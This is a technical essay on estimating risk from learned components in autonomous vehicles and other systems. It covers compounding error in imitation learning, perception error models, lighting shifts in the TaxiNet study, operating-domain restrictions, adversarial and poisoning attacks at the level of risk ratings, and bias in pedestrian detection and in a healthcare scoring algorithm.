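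Experts rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. If a driving model trained on these recordings drifts towards the edge of the road, it may reach a position they don't include. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings, a problem researchers call compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

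J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost of a run, T is the number of steps, and ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If the error rate is ε per step, the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1). If the learner is completely lost from then on, all the remaining steps are lost too. A longer task therefore gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to lose after it. When ε is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of lost steps is 4.9 in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, nearly four times as many. If the learner recovered after each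 mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The bound describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that some problems show quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, but in many others growth is slower. Growth must also level off eventually, because the total loss over T steps can't exceed T.

The bound applies to the total harm over all steps, not to the probability of an accident. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general form, roughly R × T × ε, where R is the most harm a whole run can cause. If every step can cause 1 unit of harm, R equals T and the bound is roughly T²ε. If the only harm is a crash that ends the run, R is 1 and the bound on the extra crash probability is about Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 10%. This is still an upper limit, since most departures from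 the expert's action don't cause a crash.

### Learning to recover

How much a mistake costs depends on whether anyone could recover from it. Ross and colleagues define *u* as the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + *u*Tε,

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, *u* can be as large as T and the square returns.

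To use this bound, a developer has to make the learner accurate in the situations it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) for this. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation it gets into with the correct action, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and retrains the learner. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to.

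Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. Learners trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

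In Super Mario Bros., the expert program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no examples of jumping from that position. It could match the expert on almost every recorded frame and still not finish the level.

The benefit was much smaller for reading handwritten words, where each predicted letter was fed back only as a clue to the next. Accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that the learner's predictions affected only a small part of its input. A network that misreads one letter still gets a clear image of the next, unlike a kart, whose whole view of the track changes when it steers wrongly.

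### Does the square still hold?

Later theory has made the quadratic result look less general for some systems and too optimistic for others. Foster and colleagues studied how the cost depends on the number of recorded runs, *n*. They trained the learner to minimise the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the action that the expert took. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner uses one shared set of parameters at every step, the extra cost is at most on the order of

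R × log |Π| / *n*,

where |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner could represent. The length of the task no longer appears separately. With a cost of up to 1 per step, R equals T and the growth is linear. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this, since longer tasks did not make the learner worse relative to the largest possible cost.

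This result requires the learner to be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The quadratic dependence on the number of steps remains if the learner needs separate parameters for each step, and in general if the expert acts partly at random. The result also doesn't help an engineer who knows only the error rate ε on the expert's states. Foster and colleagues agree that the older bound is tight in that case, even for a problem with three states. Their improvement comes from the way the learner trains and from the amount of data.

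Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. Guarantees like Foster's don't carry over to this setting because they rely on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do that when it chooses between a few buttons, but a network that predicts a steering angle will nearly always be off by a small amount.

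The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in, and imitating one expert in the other's system makes that system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of one such system, a network they trained by ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further from the expert's path. Random actions did worse at first, but their errors did not accumulate.

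This result describes the worst case, and it applies to learners whose action changes smoothly with the state and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. It does not conflict with the walking-robot experiment, because an ordinary robot may not resemble the systems in the proof. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the exponential growth in error. Behaviour cloning works well, for example, if the demonstrations are varied enough. But when the system is naturally unstable and the demonstrations are not varied, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid that growth in the worst case.

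Action chunking, which is common in robotics, is another way around the result. The network chooses a short sequence of actions at once, and the robot carries them out before the network gets a new observation. In the theoretical analysis in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a network that chooses an action at every step, but from an earlier state instead of the current one, reduces compounding error by exactly as much as chunking does. The benefit there seems to come from weakening the feedback between the robot's latest error and its next action, which casts doubt on the explanation that chunking works by leaving fewer decisions to get wrong. In a moving car, acting on older observations would also delay the response to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

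The controller between the network and the machine also affects how much the network's errors change the machine's motion. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) analysed robots in which the network chooses a target position and a conventional controller moves the arm towards it. Stiffness determines how hard the controller pulls towards the target, and damping how strongly it resists motion. In the standard model of such a controller, the same errors in the network's output cause larger position errors when stiffness is high and smaller ones when damping is high. A team that picks the controller settings with the lowest error on recorded data may therefore pick settings that fail more often in use. Seo's analysis assumes that errors are independent from step to step, as the taxiway model does.

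### Perception error models

Engineers who want to study persistent errors need a description of those errors. A perception error model describes the errors of the camera and network together by adding an error to the true state, as Corso and colleagues did. TaxiNet's confusion matrices are a simple model of this kind, in which the states are categories instead of numbers.

These models first proved useful in simulation. A driving simulator already records the position of every simulated car and pedestrian. To test the real perception software, it would have to render realistic images and imitate the camera, which takes a lot of computing and may still not be realistic enough. With an error model, the simulator can skip the images. It removes some objects from its own list, shifts others, and passes the result to the driving software. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis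 and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, cite researchers who estimated the failure probability of an automatic emergency braking system this way. Those researchers argued that photorealistic images may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the important features and probabilities of the errors.

A simulation covers only the situations that someone runs, which is Yan and colleagues' reason for putting the error model into the equations of control theory instead. A second paper by the same team, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes what the controller receives at each step as

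*y* = *C*ᵢ*x* + *D*ᵢ*w* + *E*ᵢ*v*.

In a car-following system, *x* would include how far the car is from its correct distance. The term with *w* is random noise, drawn anew at every step, and the term with *v* is a bias of limited size that may change slowly. The subscript *i* is the current mode, such as "detecting" or "missing", and a Markov chain switches between the modes. In the missing mode, *C*ᵢ can be zero, so the report contains no information about the true state. The model can represent errors that last, because the chain can make a miss likely to continue.

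Yan and colleagues then derive a test for whether the average squared deviation stays within a fixed limit. An invented example with one variable shows what the test involves. A deviation, such as the lean of the balanced pendulum, grows by a factor of 1.2 per step when the detector misses it and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 when the controller can correct it. The squared deviation therefore changes by a factor of 1.44 or 0.64. If 1% of frames are missed independently, the average factor is

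0.99 × 0.64 + 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.65.

This is below 1, so deviations die away. But if the detector has the same 1% miss rate and each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the average squared deviation grows without limit. Each further missed frame is 0.9 times as likely as the one before, but multiplies the squared deviation by 1.44. Since 0.9 × 1.44 is 1.30, longer misses add more to the average even though they are rarer. If misses lasted three frames on average instead of ten, the average squared deviation would stay bounded.

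A limit on the average squared deviation gives a ceiling on the probability of being more than a given distance off course at any one moment, but it does not give an accident rate. The ceiling is the average squared deviation divided by the square of the distance. If the average is 0.04 square metres, the car is more than a metre off course at most 4% of the time. The true figure is usually far lower, and the ceiling does not show whether those moments come in one long excursion or many short ones.

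To isolate the effect of perception errors, Yan and colleagues use linear equations for the vehicle's motion and simplify how the surroundings behave. Their chain switches between modes with fixed probabilities, wherever the vehicle is, so in their model a car that has drifted to the edge of its lane is no more likely to lose sight of the lane markings than one in the middle.

The taxiway model has the opposite weakness, because its error probabilities depend on where the aircraft is but not on the previous error. A confusion matrix that accounted for both would need 225 rows, one for each combination of the 15 true states (five positions and three headings) and the 15 possible previous readings. With 11,108 images, each row would have about 49 on average, and the images would have to come from continuous recordings. The rows for an aircraft that is far off the line and has just misread its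 position would probably have the fewest images, even though the next error is most likely to end in failure there.

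## Robustness: how new conditions change the risk

The TaxiNet confusion matrices combine results for images from bright and dark taxiways, but an aircraft usually taxis in one or the other. TaxiNet's error rates during a given taxi run, and so the aircraft's risk, may differ a good deal from the calculated ones.

### Which part of the risk sum changes

Natural disturbances such as rain, glare and dirt on a lens degrade the input and so raise P(*e* | *s*, *c*), the probability of an error in a given state and condition. Engineers can quantify these disturbances by using weather records to find how often it rains and testing the component in rain to find how often it errs.

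A distribution shift is a change in the mix of situations, for example when a company moves its cars to another city. If the new city has the same conditions in different proportions, only P(*c*) and P(*s* | *c*) change. In the invented day-and-night example, raising the share of night encounters from 10% to 40% raises the risk from 0.000209 to 0.000806 per encounter, although the detector performs as well as before in each condition. The company can calculate the new risk in advance if it knows the new proportions. If the city also has conditions in which nobody has tested the detector, such as snow, P(*e* | *s*, *c*) is unknown for them too.

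When a car meets a novel object, such as a sofa in the road, the sum has no term for that state *s*. A company can count how often its cars meet things that nobody listed and, if the future resembles the past, use that count to estimate how often surprises of any kind will occur. It can't estimate the error probability or the harm this way, because both depend on what the next surprise is.

Under deliberate manipulation, the frequency of a condition in ordinary traffic no longer matters, because an attacker looks for the condition that does the most damage. The risk given an attack is therefore closer to

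max over feasible *c* of Σ P(*s* | *c*) × P(*e* | *s*, *c*) × *H*(*s*, *e*), summed over *s* and *e*.

Engineers can estimate parts of the risk from deliberate attacks by attacking the component themselves. The probability that someone attacks is much harder to estimate, because it depends on people's motives and may rise once an attack is known to work.

These kinds of change overlap. Darkness is a distribution shift for a network trained on daytime images, but once engineers list it as a condition and test it separately, they can include it in the sum like any other condition.

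### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images by lighting and made a separate confusion matrix for each half. TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the correct category in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for left in 44. In the dark images, it got both right in only 499 and mistook the heading for left in 621.

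They then built a Markov chain for each kind of lighting, in the same way that Păsăreanu and colleagues had built one for all the images together. Each run consisted of two 20-step scenarios, each in one kind of lighting. The table gives the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line or turns too far from its heading.

| Lighting | Nominal start | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
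| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

In a nominal start, the aircraft is on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%. The remaining probability, up to 10%, can be spread over any other states, and the table gives the result for the worst distribution. The start at the far right also allows up to 10% for other states.

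From a nominal start, failure is 18 times as likely on a dark taxiway as on a bright one. The risk is also higher when a dark scenario comes before a bright one than when it comes after, probably because the dark scenario leaves some aircraft off the line, where even a bright scenario is dangerous.

The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the figure for a bright taxiway and a little over half the figure for a dark one. It comes from a model in which the lighting changes at random at every step, with each lighting condition as common as it was in the original images. In that model, a bright image often follows a misread dark one, which lets the controller recover. On a dark taxiway the next image is also dark, so the controller is less likely to recover.

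For TaxiNet, the pooled figure could be close to the average risk over many flights, but partly by luck. Heading accuracy over all the images was 70%, which implies that about 57% of them were dark. If 57% of flights taxied entirely in the dark and the rest entirely in the light, the average of the two results would be about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. But suppose the network misreads half of all dark images and no bright ones, and an aircraft fails only if the network misreads two images in a row. With equal numbers of dark and bright flights, the true average failure probability is 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.125. Pooling gives an error rate of 0.25 per image and a failure probability of 0.25², or 0.0625, which is half the true average. Even a correct average would be little use to an airline that flies only at night.

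All these probabilities are far too high for a real aircraft. Watson and colleagues advise readers to treat them with caution because they come from a simplified model with 15 states. The model also leaves out dusk, since lighting is either bright or dark and changes only between scenarios.

### When nobody knows the order of the conditions

A developer usually can't say in advance how many bright and dark stretches an aircraft will pass through, or in what order. Watson and colleagues give a rule that covers every order at once. For each scenario they first calculate two things from every starting state: the probability of failure, collected in a vector *b*, and the probabilities of ending in each of the other states, collected in a matrix *A*. If *x* is the list of probabilities for the starting states, the probability of failure over two scenarios is

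*x* · *b*₁ + (*xA*₁) · *b*₂.

The second term covers runs that survive the first scenario and fail in the next.

For an unknown sequence, the developer chooses a condition on the starting probabilities and checks two facts about every scenario that might occur. From any start that meets the condition, the scenario must fail with a probability of at most *e*. The runs that survive must then meet the condition again, so that the same limit holds for whatever scenario comes next. If both facts hold, each scenario leaves at least a share 1 − *e* of the runs intact, and the probability of failure over *k* scenarios is at most

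1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

Watson and colleagues found a condition that works with *e* = 0.01 for bright scenarios alone. The probability of at least one failure in ten bright scenarios is then at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they used *e* = 0.306, which raises the bound to 1 − 0.694⁵, or 84%, after five scenarios.

A two-state example adapted from the paper shows what the condition does and why the bound is loose. An aircraft that starts a scenario off the line fails with probability 0.2, is still off the line at the end with probability 0.6 and gets back near it with probability 0.2. One that starts near the line fails with probability 0.1, ends off the line with probability 0.2 and stays near it with probability 0.7. The condition is that neither state has a probability above 70%. The worst permitted start is 70% off the line, and the probability of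 failure is then

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Watson and colleagues state a limit of 0.15 for this example, but their figures give 0.17. Fifty-eight percent of the surviving aircraft are off the line, so the condition still holds. For two scenarios, the rule gives at most 1 − 0.83², or 0.311. The exact figure is 0.301, because the second scenario starts with 58% of the aircraft off the line rather than the 70% assumed in the rule.

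That gap is small, but it widens with every scenario in which the aircraft starts somewhere better than the worst permitted case. A mixture of scenarios adds a larger gap, because *e* has to cover the most dangerous scenario on the list and the rule applies that value to all of them. Ten scenarios with one dark stretch therefore get the same 97% bound as ten dark ones.

A developer could also misuse the rule by overlooking its condition. For two scenarios with *e* = 0.306, the bound is 0.518, but the table gives 0.551 for two dark scenarios from a nominal start. This doesn't contradict the bound, because some nominal starts don't meet the condition. The condition requires a failure probability of at most 0.306 in the next scenario, whether bright or dark, and a nominal start can put up to 10% of the probability on the most dangerous states. Before quoting the bound, someone has to show that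 the aircraft's start meets the condition.

### Restricted operating domains

If a component works badly in some conditions, the simplest protection is not to use the system in them. Engineers call the conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain. In the risk sum, leaving a condition out of the domain sets its P(*c*) to zero, which removes the system's risk in that condition however many errors the component would make there.

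The effect can be large. Watson and colleagues also analysed a model of a small racing car that navigates with a laser range sensor, where the conditions were the segments of the track. From a nominal start, the probability of failure was 0.069 over four right turns, 0.338 over four left turns and zero over four straights. The lowest *e* for which they found a useful condition was 0.74 when the track could contain any kind of segment, and 0.13 when it had no left turns. For a track of four segments, banning left turns reduces the bound from 99.5% to 43%.

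Watson and colleagues assumed a perfect predictor, so the racing car's controller always has the correct segment type. Some real restrictions are almost as easy to enforce, since a clock is enough to keep a car off the road at night and a map is enough to keep it off motorways. But a map made in advance doesn't show fog, a flooded lane or new roadworks. The car has to detect these itself, often with the same cameras and the same kind of network that the restriction was supposed to protect.

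Suppose the day-and-night example compared clear weather and fog instead, with the same figures. Fog makes up 10% of encounters and contributes 0.0002 to the risk. A second network detects fog 95% of the time and stops the car when it does, so only 0.5% of the original encounters still happen in fog. If the pedestrian detector still misses 2% of pedestrians in those encounters, the risk from fog falls by 95%, to 0.00001.

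That calculation treats the two networks' errors as unrelated. The fog that the second network overlooks may well be the fog in which the detector does worst, for example because low sun lights it from behind. If the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in that fog, the remaining risk is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0001.

The restriction then removes 95% of driving in fog but only half of the risk. *H* may also be higher, because a driver who gets no warning has less reason to watch the road.

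A US investigation of Tesla suggests that such errors do occur together. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver-assistance system with software that is supposed to detect when glare or airborne dust has degraded the view and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the degraded view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

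Nine crashes are not a basis for estimating how often the software fails to notice glare, because a file of crashes leaves out the drives in which it gave a timely warning. NHTSA has raised a concern but has not reached a final finding, and its summary does not specify whether the part that detects poor visibility is a learned component. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for much of the information needed to calculate the risk: which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others, and how long after that the driver gets an alert.

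Recognising the boundary reduces risk only if the system acts on it. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but still let it drive into the water. Waymo first tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps, then began work on a permanent software fix. This makes sense as a temporary measure, because Waymo can use a weather forecast to keep cars away from places that might flood without any car having to recognise standing water. However, the cars then stay away even if the roads stay dry.

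Waymo has had more trouble with closed roads. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 because its software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. The service continued on surface streets, where a map is enough to keep a car off the freeway. At the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported a recall of all 4,488 vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes. None of these reports says whether a learned component was at fault.

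### What a robustness score shows

Researchers often measure robustness by corrupting test data, for example with noise or blur, and recording how much accuracy falls. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, were among the first to do this for systems with several components. They tested a simulated self-driving car, an object tracker, a speech recogniser and a dialogue system, and common corruptions made the results significantly worse. They also measured how unfamiliar the corrupted data was to each component and how uncertain the component's output became. For some components, these measurements had little connection with errors in the system's final output. Testing a component alone can therefore overstate or understate how much its fragility matters to the system.

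A closed-loop test comes closer to measuring system risk because its result includes the consequences of each error. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks to steer and accelerate a car in a simulator built from recorded drives, and then changed the surroundings, season, weather, time of day or type of road user. For networks trained on rural roads by day, switching to a city or to night each reduced performance by about 31%. Different road users, such as animals instead of cars, reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%.

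As their title suggests, Mallak and Maalouf object to reducing such results to a single score, and the risk sum shows why. If we ignore combinations of conditions, a car that does 70% of its driving in the dark would lose about 22% of its performance on average, while one that does 70% of its driving in moderate rain would lose about 5%. Both cars could use the same network with the same robustness score, because the score depends on the mix of conditions the testers chose.

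Combinations of changes make this harder because their losses do not add up. Some pairs partly offset each other, while changing both the season and the time of day was particularly damaging. An analyst therefore needs a separate error rate for each combination. The study's categories are coarse (two kinds of surroundings, four seasons, three kinds of weather, day or night, and two kinds of road user), but they already give 96 combinations, although a few, such as snow in summer, hardly matter.

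The network with the highest robustness score may also be too slow to use. A small network trained from scratch completed 57.2% of the drives in unfamiliar conditions. When Mallak and Maalouf gave it image features from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained on general image collections, the figure rose to 88.5%. But BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds to process each image, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels nearly 24 metres in that time. Features from another model, CLIP, gave 86.4% at about 67 milliseconds per image. For a car that has to stop for pedestrians, the network using CLIP is the better choice, even though it is slightly less robust.

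These are still success rates in a simulator, and a failed drive is not always harmful. Tests built around dangerous events come closer to measuring harm. *LaWanle* (2026) cites one with 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned driving policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%. Policies that scored better on recorded data did not reliably do better in these events. The test compares whole driving policies, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from perception. The best learned policy's 38% failure rate is also not an accident rate, because the events are much harder than everyday driving.

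### Attacks

Risk is harder to estimate from a detector's score for robustness to attacks than from its score for robustness to rain, because an attacker can choose the conditions that make the detector fail. Suppose each trial puts a different sticker design on the back of a van, and a detector overlooks the van in 6% of trials, compared with 60% for an older detector. If the designs used on the road were picked at random, the newer detector would overlook the van a tenth as often. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can test designs beforehand and use only one that works. If each design has an independent 6% chance of working, ten attempts give a 46% chance of finding one. The score is therefore a better measure of how long the search takes than of the risk once it succeeds.

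The score also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A component that resists all of them may still fail against a newer method, so the measured failure rate is the minimum that a capable attacker could achieve. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, write that this vulnerability may be inherent in how deep neural networks separate one class from another. If so, more training data would not fully remove it.

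When analysts don't know how often an attack will happen, they usually rate its risk instead of calculating it. Pavlitska and colleagues combine two procedures from car-industry standards. For accidental failures, the analyst rates how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether a driver could still prevent it. For attacks, the analyst rates the impact and the feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack. In one attack, a sticker makes a network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle. Pavlitska and colleagues rate this risk as high because the impact is high and the feasibility is medium (the attacker has to get close to the vehicle). They consider slipping manipulated images into the training data more feasible, and also rate that risk as high.

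Three researchers assigned these ratings by judgement, not measurement, although other teams have demonstrated sticker attacks on several kinds of driving perception. An analyst can use the ratings to decide which attacks to defend against first. But a rating of "high" can't be added to the 0.000209 from the pedestrian example, so the analyst has to report the risk of attack separately. A developer who reports only the calculated figure is assuming, usually without saying so, that nobody will attack the system.

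## Bias: errors that lean one way or fall on one group

A component can also fail systematically without an attacker. Bias can mean that its errors lean in one direction, which changes where a machine ends up, or that its error rates differ between groups, which affects who gets hurt or goes without help.

### A constant offset

Take an invented warehouse vehicle that estimates its distance from a rack. Each reading contains random noise with a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1 metre, and the readings are also 0.3 metres too long on average. If the vehicle averages *n* independent readings, the mean squared error is

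*b*² + σ²/*n*,

where *b* is the offset and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For one reading this is 0.09 + 1, so the offset hardly matters. For 100 readings it is 0.09 + 0.01. Averaging has cut the noise from 1 metre to 0.1 metres, but the offset is still 0.3 metres.

The harm from the offset depends on the margin. Suppose the vehicle is set to stop 0.2 metres short of the rack and the remaining noise follows a normal distribution. Noise alone would make it hit the rack in 2.3% of attempts, but with the offset it would do so in 84%. An offset of the same size in the other direction would make it stop too early, which wastes space but does no damage.

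A controller does some averaging of its own, because it responds only partly to each new reading. Consider a car that keeps a set gap behind another car and corrects a fraction *k* of the error it measures at each step. If *x* is the true error in the gap and *w* is the noise, then

next *x* = *x* − *k*(*x* + *b* + *w*).

On average, *x* settles at −*b* whatever the value of *k*. The controller makes the measured gap correct, so the true gap is 0.3 metres too short. With noise of 1 metre, the gap varies by about 0.23 metres when *k* is 0.1 and by about 0.10 metres when *k* is 0.02. Lowering *k* smooths out more noise, but it makes the controller react more slowly and doesn't reduce the offset.

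A naturally unstable system can magnify an offset. In the earlier example with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, adding an offset makes the system settle at a deviation twice as large as the offset.

Yan and colleagues test whether the average squared deviation stays bounded. The test doesn't include noise or bias, but both affect how large the remaining deviation is, so a vehicle can pass and still settle in the wrong place. Their car-following simulation combines bias with noise and frequent misses, so it doesn't show the effect of bias alone. A rough calculation from the settings of one of their controllers suggests that errors of 0.01 metres in position and 0.01 metres per second in speed would leave the car about 5 centimetres too close to the one ahead. Most of that comes from the speed error, which the controller offsets with an error in the gap.

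Engineers can subtract a constant offset once they know it, but an offset that depends on what is in the image is harder to correct. For example, a component might estimate a pedestrian's distance from their height in the image by assuming that everyone is 1.7 metres tall. A child 1.2 metres tall who is 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 28 metres, so the component places the child 8 metres too far away. If the developer corrects the average offset measured on a test set made up mostly of adults, the error for children will remain.

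### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. The researchers labelled 19,524 people in the images as adults and 591 as children. The table shows the results for three of the detectors and the average for all eight.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
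|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. The size of the disparity depends on how one measures it. The ratio of children missed to adults missed is much larger for Faster R-CNN than for CSP, but Faster R-CNN misses only about half as many children.

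A detection threshold can make errors fall more heavily on one group. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the software ignores anything below a set value. Suppose adults' scores average two standard deviations above the threshold and children's only one. If the scores are normally distributed, the detector misses 2.3% of adults and 15.9% of children. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation cuts the miss rates to 0.13% for adults and 2.3% for children. The gap between the groups shrinks from 13.6 percentage points to 2.1, but the ratio of children's miss rate to adults' rises from 7 to 17. The lower threshold also makes the car brake for more false alarms.

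Differences by gender were negligible by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The average difference by skin tone was only 0.44 points, but three general-purpose object detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people, while three detectors designed to detect pedestrians missed slightly more dark-skinned people, by amounts that could be chance. The skin-tone labels came from a single collection of images.

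The difference in detection between children and adults was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, but only 20.1 over all images. The averages imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night images. Because every group is harder to detect at night, this lowers the overall result for adults more than for children and makes the difference look smaller than it is in either condition.

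The small number of children also means that even a large difference in miss rates can fail a significance test. Li and colleagues report that three of the detectors designed for pedestrians no longer showed significant age bias in rain, but the average difference in rain was 21.6 points, almost the same as in dry weather. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that they are based on about 20 children.

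Size probably explains much of the age difference, because children take up fewer pixels and small objects are hard to detect. Knowing this would help in fixing the detector, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a child the detector misses. Distance matters more for the risk, because a car has more time to react to a child who is farther away. A useful comparison would therefore match children and adults by distance. Matching them by height in the image would compare, for example, a child at 20 metres with an adult at 28 metres.

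### From missed images to unequal harm

Li and colleagues counted misses in still images, and no car in their study had to brake. Their results supply only one factor in the risk to a person in group *g*:

risk(*g*) = encounters(*g*) × miss rate(*g*) × harm per miss(*g*).

If children meet fewer cars at night, their lower exposure will offset some of the higher miss rate. If they step into the road with less warning, the car has less time to recover from a miss. Other sensors may find the people the camera misses. Multiplying group averages can also mislead, as it did in the day-and-night example.

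The rest of the system can also magnify the disparity. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a car hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses them in five consecutive images. With the average miss rates above and independent errors, the probability is 0.439⁵, or 1.6%, for a child and 0.238⁵, or 0.08%, for an adult. The ratio between child and adult grows from 1.8 for one image to about 22 for five. If the detector instead misses a person either in all five images or in none, the ratio stays at 1.8. The same test results can therefore lead to very different disparities in crash risk, depending on how errors are correlated across images.

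### When the target is wrong

A component can also treat two groups unequally while predicting its target accurately for both. US health systems used commercial software to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score from the software.

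Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the software's inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

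The software didn't use race as an input. The problem was its target. The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the developer had trained the software to predict next year's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims. A score *R* is calibrated across groups for an outcome *Y* if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. For costs this was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. For illness it was false, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A patient who gets less care costs less, so an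 accurate prediction of costs gives that patient a lower score.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be exchanged were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result depends on measuring need by the number of recorded chronic conditions, which may leave out undiagnosed illnesses in people who see doctors less often.

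Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models to predict different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. The patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total costs.

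Doctors made the final decisions for most candidates, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients among them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The scores therefore still shaped who got extra care. These figures cover only enrolment, so they don't measure how much illness the extra care would have prevented.

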